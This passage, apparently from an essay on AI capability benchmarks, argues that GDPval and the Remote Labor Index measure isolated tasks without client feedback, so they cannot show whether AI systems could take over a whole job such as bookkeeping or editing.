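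Neither kind of test lasts long enough to measure how well a system does in a job. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the system starts each task afresh and gets no client feedback on the previous one. A score close to 100% on both would be strong evidence that firms could hand over many separate pieces of digital work. To find out whether firms could hand over a bookkeeper's or an editor's whole job, examiners would need something like the six-month trial that would test Patel's objection.
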